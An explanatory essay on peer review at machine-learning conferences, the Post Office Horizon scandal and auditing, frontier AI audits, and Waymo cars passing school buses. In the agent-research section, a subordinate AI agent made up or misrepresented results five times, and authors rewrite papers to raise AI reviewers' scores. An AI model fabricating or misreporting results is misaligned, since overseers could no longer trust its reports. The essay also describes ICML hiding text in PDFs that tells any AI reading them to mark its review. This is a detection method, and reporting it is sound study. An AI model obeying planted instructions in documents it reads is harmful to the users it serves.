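NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, its chairs sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees, which judged them independently. In 2021, the chairs did the same with 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again.

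The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of their decisions, but this is consistent with each committee rejecting about half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each accepts 25 papers in 100, and 12 or 13 of these are the same, they disagree on about 25 papers. If each chose its 25 papers at random, they would disagree on 37 or 38.

Reviewers can disagree even when none of them has missed an error. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, trace the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Two competent committees can agree on what a paper did and still differ on whether it is interesting. Still, the experiments, including those with planted errors, together show that acceptance was weak evidence of a paper's soundness well before anyone could write one with a language model.

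### Invented references in accepted papers

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 invented citations in 51 papers (a heading on the same page gives 53), including 13 in a single paper. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. Some of the citations looked wrong at a glance. One named "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors, another "Firstname Lastname and Others", and three had preprint numbers ending in "XXXX".

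GPTZero's program flags every citation it can't find online, and a person then decides whether the citation is fake. The company counted errors typical of language models, such as made-up authors or a blend of two real titles, and excluded misspellings, dead links and other plausibly human slips. It claims to catch 99 of every 100 flawed citations but says only that its rate of false alarms is "higher".

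The missing figure matters because nearly all references are genuine. If each of the 4,841 papers had 50 references, the program would have checked about 242,000. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to sort through about 2,400 false alarms.

The company also had a commercial interest in a striking result. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the firm to check future submissions after an earlier investigation found 50 invented citations in papers under review there. But researchers using other tools have found the same problem. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a checker they give away in *Phantom References*. Nature (2026) reports an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

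| Source | Papers | What counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least one invented citation, confirmed by a person | About 1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | At least two references that probably don't exist or name largely the wrong authors | About 5% |
| Nature | Three computer-science conferences | At least one possibly invented citation | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
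| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026, an education conference | At least one invented reference, confirmed by a person | 2.3% |

The figures depend heavily on how cautious the researchers were. Most of the suspicious references in *Testing Our Foundations* turned out to be ordinary mistakes, valid variants or faulty database entries. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) sorts unmatched references into broken links, probable misreadings by the software and references with no discernible match, and treats only the last group as likely to be invented. Automated counts made without this step will be too high, whereas GPTZero's list is a minimum count.

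An invented reference does not prove that the research is bad. NeurIPS told Fortune that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference. After GPTZero published its list, one research team supplied the real article it had meant to cite. The printed reference had the right first author, but the model had apparently made up the title and the other names.

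### Why reviewers don't look references up

Checking every reference could take as long as the rest of the review. In the only trial in *Impact of interventions* that measured time, *BMJ* reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript. Two recent machine-learning papers discussed below have 52 and 69 references. At two minutes per reference, a reviewer would need 104 minutes to look up those in the first paper and 138 minutes for the second.

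Conferences don't expect reviewers to check every reference. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A false reference in the background section rarely affects whether an experiment worked, so a reviewer with limited time has good reason to read the methods instead. Invented references were also rare until recently.

Reviewers also have less time for each paper. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and conferences have had to recruit less experienced people to read them.

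### Reviews written by machines

Reviewers can use the same AI tools as authors. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector made by Pangram Labs classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model for spelling and grammar, but regarded having one write the whole review as a possible breach of its code of ethics.

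Pangram's detector sorts text into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited. But hardly anyone could have polished those reviews with a chatbot, so the control doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes a polished human review for an AI-generated one.

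In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors mistake polished human reviews for machine-written ones. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the fully machine-written reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished ones as AI. GPTZero's detector caught 95.8% of the fully machine-written reviews, and wrongly labelled 1% of the human reviews and 3.4% of the polished ones. If every reviewer at a conference with 75,000 reviews had polished their own text, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

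Mistakes about polished reviews can explain only a small part of the 21%. Even if every human ICLR reviewer had used a model for polishing, these mistakes would account for about 3 percentage points. Reviews that a model wrote up from a reviewer's notes are the larger source of uncertainty. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a rival detector and compares it with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. It classed 5% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 61% as human reviews refined by a model, while Pangram's classed 24% and 32% that way. Nobody knows the true labels. Pangram sells detection, and Emi urges conferences to adopt it, so the company had no commercial reason to prefer the lower figure.

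Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. Another explanation is that careless reviewers may both use more AI and score more generously. But when Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models review 60 ICLR papers from scratch for *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the average scores were 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

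ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of two reviewing policies on a subset of papers and reviewers. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the work. The policies led to almost identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and scores.

Many reviewers broke the rules, so that doesn't show that language models have no effect on reviews. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, so use may have been more common than reviewers admitted, though permitted grammar checkers could account for some of the difference.

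ICML also hid text in the submitted PDFs that instructed any model reading the file to put a secret mark in its review. According to Baumann and colleagues, this flagged about 1% of all reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers in response. The method is much less likely than a detector to flag a reviewer because of her writing style. However, it catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model, and a careful reviewer can remove the mark.

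ICLR put more weight on the content of the review. It requires reviewers to disclose their use of models and holds them responsible for the output. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* explains that reviewers who submit false claims or invented references can have their own papers rejected. Like Florida's rule on legal citations, this policy penalises errors whatever their source. But someone still has to find the errors, and the authors under review are the most likely to look for them.

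### When author and reviewer use similar models

Suppose an author asks a language model to criticise a draft, corrects every error it finds and submits the paper. A reviewer then asks the same model to criticise the paper. The model might catch 90% of the errors in an average draft, but the errors left in this one are those it has already missed. The second reading may add almost nothing, even though the conference counts it as an independent review.

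Using a different model helps only if its reviews raise different points. Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of reviews of the same paper on a scale where 1 means identical in content and wording. AI reviews were more alike, averaging 0.882 compared with 0.811 for human reviews. One model used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, whatever their subject.

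The scores showed a similar pattern, correlating at 0.49 between different AI reviewers but at only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. Human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did across 8,015 papers. The acceptance result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people deciding had read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked machine-written.

Authors can exploit AI reviewers' shared preferences. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each paper's source file and an AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised the average AI reviewer score by 0.45 points without any new science. Conferences generally let authors use models to improve their writing, so an author could do this openly. Model judges also tend to favour text from models similar to themselves, so some authors may benefit without trying.

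Human reviewers, by contrast, seem to resist AI-written text. Emi found that ICLR papers with more of it received lower scores on average. That resistance might disappear if more reviewers delegated their judgement to AI.

### Two papers by agents

An AI agent can now carry out a whole research project, so reviewers must judge its choices as well as its references. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. An agent worked on each question without access to the original paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the result on a conference review form. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

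The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One paper asked whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers could adjust separately. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found several faults:

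- The agent had picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason.
- It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which may be circular.
- Its training texts were few and poorly justified. Africa thought this largely explained why it had failed to produce the harmful behaviour that it wanted to study.
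- Its approach did no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

The other paper was about an alarm to warn when new data make a model for tabular data less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm the agent proposed instead seemed to him to be either a published method or part of another. It also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones. The agent had compared it with its own reconstruction of a rival method, although the original code was public.

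An ordinary reviewer could have seen many of these faults. An AI reviewer given only the finished paper and a review form also objected to the hand-picked traits, the word counts and the general claim based on a few failed signals. Only a reviewer who knew the field could have recognised the borrowed alarm, or realised that the harmful behaviour is hard to produce with so little training text. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

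Other problems were visible only in the agents' logs. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small early tests and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Five times, a subordinate agent made up or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught it each time. A reviewer who saw only the paper would not know how much depended on that internal check.

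The result offers limited reassurance about peer review, because Africa and Nguyen had spent months on the questions and knew that a machine had written the papers. An ordinary reviewer has a few hours and may be new to the topic. The agents also reported their limitations candidly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead. A persuasive paper with one silent error in its analysis would be a harder test.

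The study covered only two papers. Africa and Nguyen co-authored it and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They published the reviews so that other experts can judge them.

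### Checking references and re-running analyses

Automated reference checks are the easiest improvement. A scan by Russinovich and colleagues cost about $0.04 per paper, so checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900. People would also need to spend time on false alarms. As in the courts, authors should have a chance to explain unmatched references before anyone considers a penalty.

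These checks could also hide a useful warning sign. Russinovich and colleagues chose to check references because these are much easier to verify than technical claims, and an author who leaves in a made-up source may have been careless elsewhere too. Once authors run the checker before submitting, they will remove the false references but may leave in unsupported claims.

If a conference requires code and data, someone can re-run the analysis. This should expose results that an author or agent made up, and numbers that the code does not produce. Agents could do much of the re-running, since Kirgis and colleagues report that models can reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago.

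The agents supplied code for their results, but re-running it would have done little to expose the main faults in the two agent papers, because it would have produced the same numbers from the same hand-picked traits. Re-running code also repeats any mistakes in it. To find those, somebody has to write the analysis afresh from a description of the method, and even then, as Knight and Leveson showed, two programmers may misunderstand the same point. For research by agents, conferences could ask for the logs as well as the code, so that reviewers could see which ideas the agent abandoned and how small a test it ran before abandoning them.

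### Limiting submissions

When papers are easy to produce and reviewing is inconsistent, submitting in bulk is worthwhile. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A limit of three submissions per person would cut this to 27%. It would also make acceptances better evidence of how good a research system is, because a developer can currently submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the successes. But a limit would also restrict productive human researchers, and groups could get around it by dividing papers among their members.

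ICML instead requires qualified authors to review, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of papers, but this doesn't ensure careful reviews. Survey respondents who broke the rules on using language models often blamed their workload, and people who review only because they must may be especially tempted to break them.

Organisers can also filter out machine-written papers. NeurIPS ran Pangram's detector on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 273 of them (28.2%), the detector found AI-generated text in every section it examined. After also considering authors' declarations and submission patterns, the organisers rejected 178 submissions for substantial AI use.

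Saha and colleagues explain why a paper-level test might be safer than a test on a single review. If the detector's errors were independent across passages, it would almost never flag half the passages in a paper that a person wrote and a model only polished. But an author whose style triggers a false alarm in one passage may trigger false alarms throughout the paper, in which case 50 flagged passages would be little better evidence than one.

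### Testing AI reviewers on planted errors

An AI reviewer that finds errors people miss would be valuable even if its overall judgement were poor. In the experiment where one of 79 human reviews found the inserted flaw, GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. AAAI, another large AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including the detection of technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely than the human ones to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors.

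That second weakness affected the agents' papers. The AI reviews mentioned several of the faults that Africa and Nguyen considered most serious, but listed them alongside many trivial ones. The agents responded with caveats and small corrections, and never started again with a better design. They also gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

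Kirgis and colleagues' results don't show whether the stricter AI reviewer could tell sound papers from flawed ones. It never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would include sound papers as well as altered ones, which Schroter's did not, and would count false objections as well as missed errors. It should also include mistakes that AI agents have actually made, since a reviewer that finds deliberately inserted human errors may still miss errors that both it and the model that wrote the paper tend to make.

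Narrower tasks may suit both machines and inexperienced people. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers using an online tool detected inadequate reporting of medical trials more accurately than journals' usual process. A conference could similarly have programs check references and re-run code while experts judge whether the data and experiments can answer the question. If it also wants an AI review, it should collect the human reviews first, so that the experts don't simply adopt the machine's list of faults.

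## The Post Office Horizon system and the limits of audit

An auditor who tests a system against figures that the system itself produced can miss its errors, just as a reviewer who re-runs faulty code gets the same faulty numbers. Britain's Post Office tested Horizon, the Fujitsu accounting software that its branches began using in 1999, this way for years. Horizon was ordinary software with no machine learning, but the same fault could occur in any branch, often with no warning that something had gone wrong.

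### Shortfalls taken for theft

Subpostmasters run most post offices under contract as their own small businesses, often inside a shop. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much money the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the money. If there was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and usually expected the subpostmaster to repay it.

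A cash count can't show what caused a shortfall. Someone may have stolen the money, given a customer too much change or mistyped an entry, or Horizon's figure may have been too high. The Post Office tended to assume dishonesty or carelessness. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

Subpostmasters also had to declare their accounts correct before starting a new period. Some who could neither explain a shortfall nor afford to repay it declared money they didn't have so that they could open the next morning. They then faced charges of false accounting, which was much easier to prove than theft. The declaration was supposed to make someone answerable for the figures, but it led people to certify figures containing errors they had not made.

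A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in 2025. The report concluded that courts had convicted approximately 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 went to prison. The inquiry heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide and blamed Horizon or the Post Office, ten of whom had attempted it. Williams did not rule out "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and the suicides of 13 others. About 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

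A special Act of 2024 has since overturned 611 convictions, and claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants thought many could not deal with the letters because of trauma, fear and mistrust.

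### One delivery recorded four times

In December 2019, the High Court (2019) found in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects. The judge, Sir Peter Fraser, described them in a *Technical Appendix* to the judgment (Fraser, 2019). One of the easiest to understand came to light in October 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland. The subpostmaster there also ran a part-time counter in another village, called an outreach service, and had to take cash to it.

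1. The subpostmaster sent £8,000 from the main branch in a pouch with its own barcode.
2. At the outreach counter, the subpostmaster scanned the barcode and pressed Enter to record that the money had arrived.
3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, four times in all.
4. Horizon recorded a new delivery of £8,000 each time. Its figure for the cash at the outreach counter rose by £32,000, although only £8,000 had arrived.

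An auditor who counted the cash at the outreach counter and compared it with Horizon's figure would now have found £24,000 missing. If she had counted again, or asked a colleague to count, the result would have been the same, because the error was in the Horizon figure she was checking the cash against.

Other records could have exposed the error. The main branch had sent out £8,000, but the same pouch number appeared four times among the arrivals, even though a pouch can be received only once. An auditor who compared arrivals with dispatches would have noticed this quickly.

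Fujitsu later searched its records for other pouch numbers that appeared more than once and found 112 instances in 88 branches over about five years. In 108 of them, the Post Office or the subpostmaster had already corrected the accounts. This is partly reassuring, but people had treated each false entry as an isolated mistake, and the fault remained in the software. A subpostmaster who reversed a duplicate entry would naturally have assumed she had pressed a key too often.

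Another fault could make an audit show no discrepancy when the accounts were wrong. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) places it in Horizon Online, the newer version of the software, in 2010, mostly between August and October. When the cash did not match Horizon's figure at the end of an accounting period, the program prompted the user to choose how to handle the difference. If the user cancelled and then continued into the next period, the difference disappeared from the branch's accounts but remained in the Post Office's central ones.

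Suppose a branch was £1,000 short when this happened. Its accounts would appear to balance, and an auditor who counted the cash would find nothing wrong. Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed restoring such differences by changing the branches' records. If they had done so, the auditor could have counted the same cash a week later and found £1,000 missing. The staff's notes listed the possible effect on ongoing court cases among the risks of the fault becoming known.

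### The presumption that the computer was working

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in English criminal courts could use a computer's records only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body. The Commission had relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. That view leaves out silent errors, such as a duplicate delivery that looks just like a real one.

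After the repeal, courts fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The prosecution still had to prove the defendant's guilt, but it could rely on Horizon's figure without first proving it right. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that anyone who doubted the computer had the burden of challenging it.

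A subpostmaster could seldom show that Horizon was at fault. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's technical logs and its list of known errors, and she could hardly ask for the right entries without knowing what had gone wrong. Usually she could only deny taking the money, which was weak evidence because a guilty person would deny it too.

The presumption also encourages courts to consider a system's overall reliability, when they need to know how often a shortfall like the one before them comes from the software. Suppose that, in one year, 20 subpostmasters out of 10,000 steal from their branches, and that Horizon is right in 99.8% of branches. It will then create false shortfalls in about 20 others. A prosecutor could truthfully call the system 99.8% reliable, even though about half of the 40 people with shortfalls would be innocent.

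The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for regular review of computer systems and disclosure of their technical standards and performance. The society also wanted the government to consider similar safeguards in civil cases, where an organisation may use a computer's figures to claim money. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny for computer evidence, with the burden of proof on the prosecution.

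Courts could not practically hear expert evidence about every computer record, because prosecutors use such records in great numbers, including for driving offences, and most are undisputed. The peers who tried to change the law in 2026 took account of this in their second attempt. In February they had proposed simply bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed instead that courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenges it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

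Whether that would have helped a subpostmaster depends on what counts as a reasonable challenge. If she had to identify a particular fault first, she would have been little better off than under the presumption. The rules would have needed to let her see the logs as soon as she disputed the figure.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal after the debate. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood the minister to prefer a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He accepted that this might be right but said that it would leave an "absurdity" in place. He also cited the minister's letter to him about stricter rules abroad. In France, for example, prosecutors have to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols.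 He pointed out that courts in those countries still function. This is a fair answer to the worry about cost, but it doesn't show that those courts make fewer mistakes.

No replacement for the presumption seems to be in force yet. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October 2026, leave the rules on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged, although a new procedure for challenging computer evidence would fit naturally there. The government had stopped taking evidence nearly 18 months before that date.

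### What random checks can find

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so they often check a random sample. Suppose that a fault affects a share *p* of cases. A single random check misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one faulty case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of cases with the fault | 100 checks | 500 checks | 3,000 checks |
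|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A random sample of 500 cases will more often than not contain no example of a fault that affects one case in 1,000. The fault found at Dalmellington was much rarer. The Post Office has more than 11,000 branches, so the fault's 112 instances in five years amount to about one for every 6,000 monthly branch accounts. An auditor who examined 500 of those accounts at random would have had about an 8% chance of coming across one.

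The auditor would also have had to recognise a faulty case when she saw one. If she recognises only a share *r* of them, the chance of finding the fault falls to 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, *n* at 500 and *r* at 20%, it is less than 10% instead of 39%. For an auditor who only compares the cash with Horizon's figure, *r* is zero, because a false shortfall looks exactly like a theft. Even auditing every branch in the country this way would not have exposed the fault, and it would have led the Post Office to accuse more people.

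The formula also assumes that the auditor picks cases at random from all those that the fault could affect. Software faults often occur only under particular conditions, such as a delivery to an outreach counter. If her sample includes no outreach counters, she will not find the fault, however many cases she checks. The American rule that lets auditors test an automated control only once has a similar weakness, because a test with a single ordinary delivery would probably have shown Horizon working correctly.

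A systematic error found in one clerk's work has probably occurred elsewhere under the same conditions, so checking more of that clerk's work isn't enough. The auditor should establish what those conditions are and search all the records for them, as Fujitsu did with the pouch numbers. A computer can quickly search millions of records for a duplicate number, so there is no good reason to check only a sample. The operator should also contact everyone whose accounts the search finds, because people who have quietly repaid a false shortfall may never complain.

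But a search of this kind finds only faults that somebody already knows how to describe. To discover new ones, auditors still need to take samples and compare them with something other than the system's own figures.

### What a better audit would have needed

Much of what Horizon recorded could be checked against outside records. Cash centres had records of the money they sent to each branch, banks had records of their customers' deposits and withdrawals, and customers had receipts. An auditor could have used these to recalculate the expected figure for a sample of branches without relying on Horizon's total. Some of these records came from other computers with their own faults, but two unrelated systems are unlikely to both duplicate the same delivery. If all the records depended on Horizon, however, their agreement would be no better evidence than a match between two ledger entries that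 a program posted from one typed figure.

To find out why the figures disagree, the auditor needs logs that show what staff typed, what the program did with it, and who has changed the records since. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, so a log of what happened at the counter would not have been enough. The auditor also needs the supplier's list of known faults. An auditor who knew of the fault with deliveries could have checked for it at every branch with an unexplained shortfall.

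Someone also has to keep these records. In a 2026 report described by The Justice Gap, a committee of MPs expressed concern that many people with a right to compensation may be overlooked because records are incomplete. The committee also raised the possibility of further miscarriages of justice involving Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reported that campaigners were urging the Post Office to stop opposing appeals against Capture convictions. These cases are decades old, and evidence that might have settled them may be gone.

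Pooled complaints can reveal a fault before anyone understands its cause. One subpostmaster who reports a doubled delivery may have made a mistake. If 20 subpostmasters who have never met describe the same thing on the same kind of screen, the software is a much more likely explanation. Helpline staff were able to notice such patterns, provided that someone compared the calls and recorded the symptoms before deciding who was to blame. The subpostmasters eventually had to pool their complaints themselves, in court. They won a settlement of about £58 million, but City AM reports that most of it went on legal fees.

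The auditor must also be free to report that the operator is at fault, and she is hardly independent if the operator can dismiss her for doing so. The Post Office investigated shortfalls, demanded repayment and brought most of the prosecutions itself, and it stood to lose money and credibility if Horizon was wrong. City AM reports Williams's finding that managers at the Post Office and Fujitsu "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data were accurate. In 2012 the Post Office brought in Second Sight, an outside firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. It ended the firm's work in 2015, after Second Sight had criticised its handling of cases.

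### Assurance levels for AI companies

Similar requirements appear in a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's claims about safety and security, based on deep access to information that the public can't see. Because audits differ in how much they can establish, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

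- At AAL-1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
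- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted. At AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

An ordinary Post Office branch audit would not reach even AAL-1, the first level, because it examined the subpostmaster and assumed the software worked. An AAL-1 audit of Horizon might also have failed. If managers maintained that the data were accurate, an auditor who relied heavily on their statements could well have repeated the claim.

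An AAL-2 audit would probably have been enough to find Horizon's faults. The evidence was in Fujitsu's own records, and an auditor with direct access to the list of known errors, the logs and the support staff could have found it without ruling out every possible deception. She would also have looked at how the Post Office used Horizon's figures in its investigations, which was the source of much of the harm. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging one component in isolation when the risk comes from how it interacts with the rest of the organisation, as a branch audit did if it looked only at the cash drawer.

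Audit findings can also go out of date. Horizon Online replaced its predecessor in 2010 and introduced the fault that made discrepancies disappear, so a perfect audit in 2009 would not have found it. AI systems change more often, and an audit of one may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions its findings depend on, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep assessments with continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

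To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. A separate body modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The standard contracts would also need to cover dismissal, or an AI company could end an inconvenient audit as the Post Office ended Second Sight's.

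Nobody has yet shown that audits at the higher levels catch more faults. The levels describe what auditors can see and how much they take on trust, but an auditor with more access may still not recognise an error. An auditor of Horizon could compare its figures with a delivery slip, but one checking whether a language model gives safe medical advice may have to ask doctors, who sometimes disagree. Researchers could measure *r* by planting known faults in a test copy of a system and counting how many the auditors find, much as they have done with errors in scientific papers.

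The proposal also does more for investors, insurers and regulators than for someone accused on the basis of a faulty system's output. Companies would have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit and could publish a shortened or redacted report, while the full one would go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A subpostmaster facing trial needed the details that a company would be most inclined to redact, such as the fact that Horizon could record one pouch four times. An organisation that wants to use a system's output against someone should have to tell that person about the known faults that could have produced it and hand over the logs for the case.

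## Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses

Horizon's faults stayed hidden for years partly because nobody in a branch could watch the software go wrong, but driverless cars make their errors on public roads, where other people can film them. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded driverless taxis passing buses that had stopped for children. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side, is out.

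### From the first violation to the recall

Waymo released a new version of its driving software on 20 August 2025 and had installed it in most of its cars by mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the errors to the combination of an existing feature, which kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and a change in how the new release predicted other road users' movements. As a result, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and drove it on to make room while the stop arm was still out.

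The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, near students who were getting off. The two accounts may describe the same event. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but the agency thought there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

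News from Atlanta also led the Austin school district to search its own footage. No bus driver had reported anything, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

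Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found the fault while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated every car between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the district in writing that updates were in place. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district objected that five of the 19 violations had happened since that assurance. In one violation, a car had driven past while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

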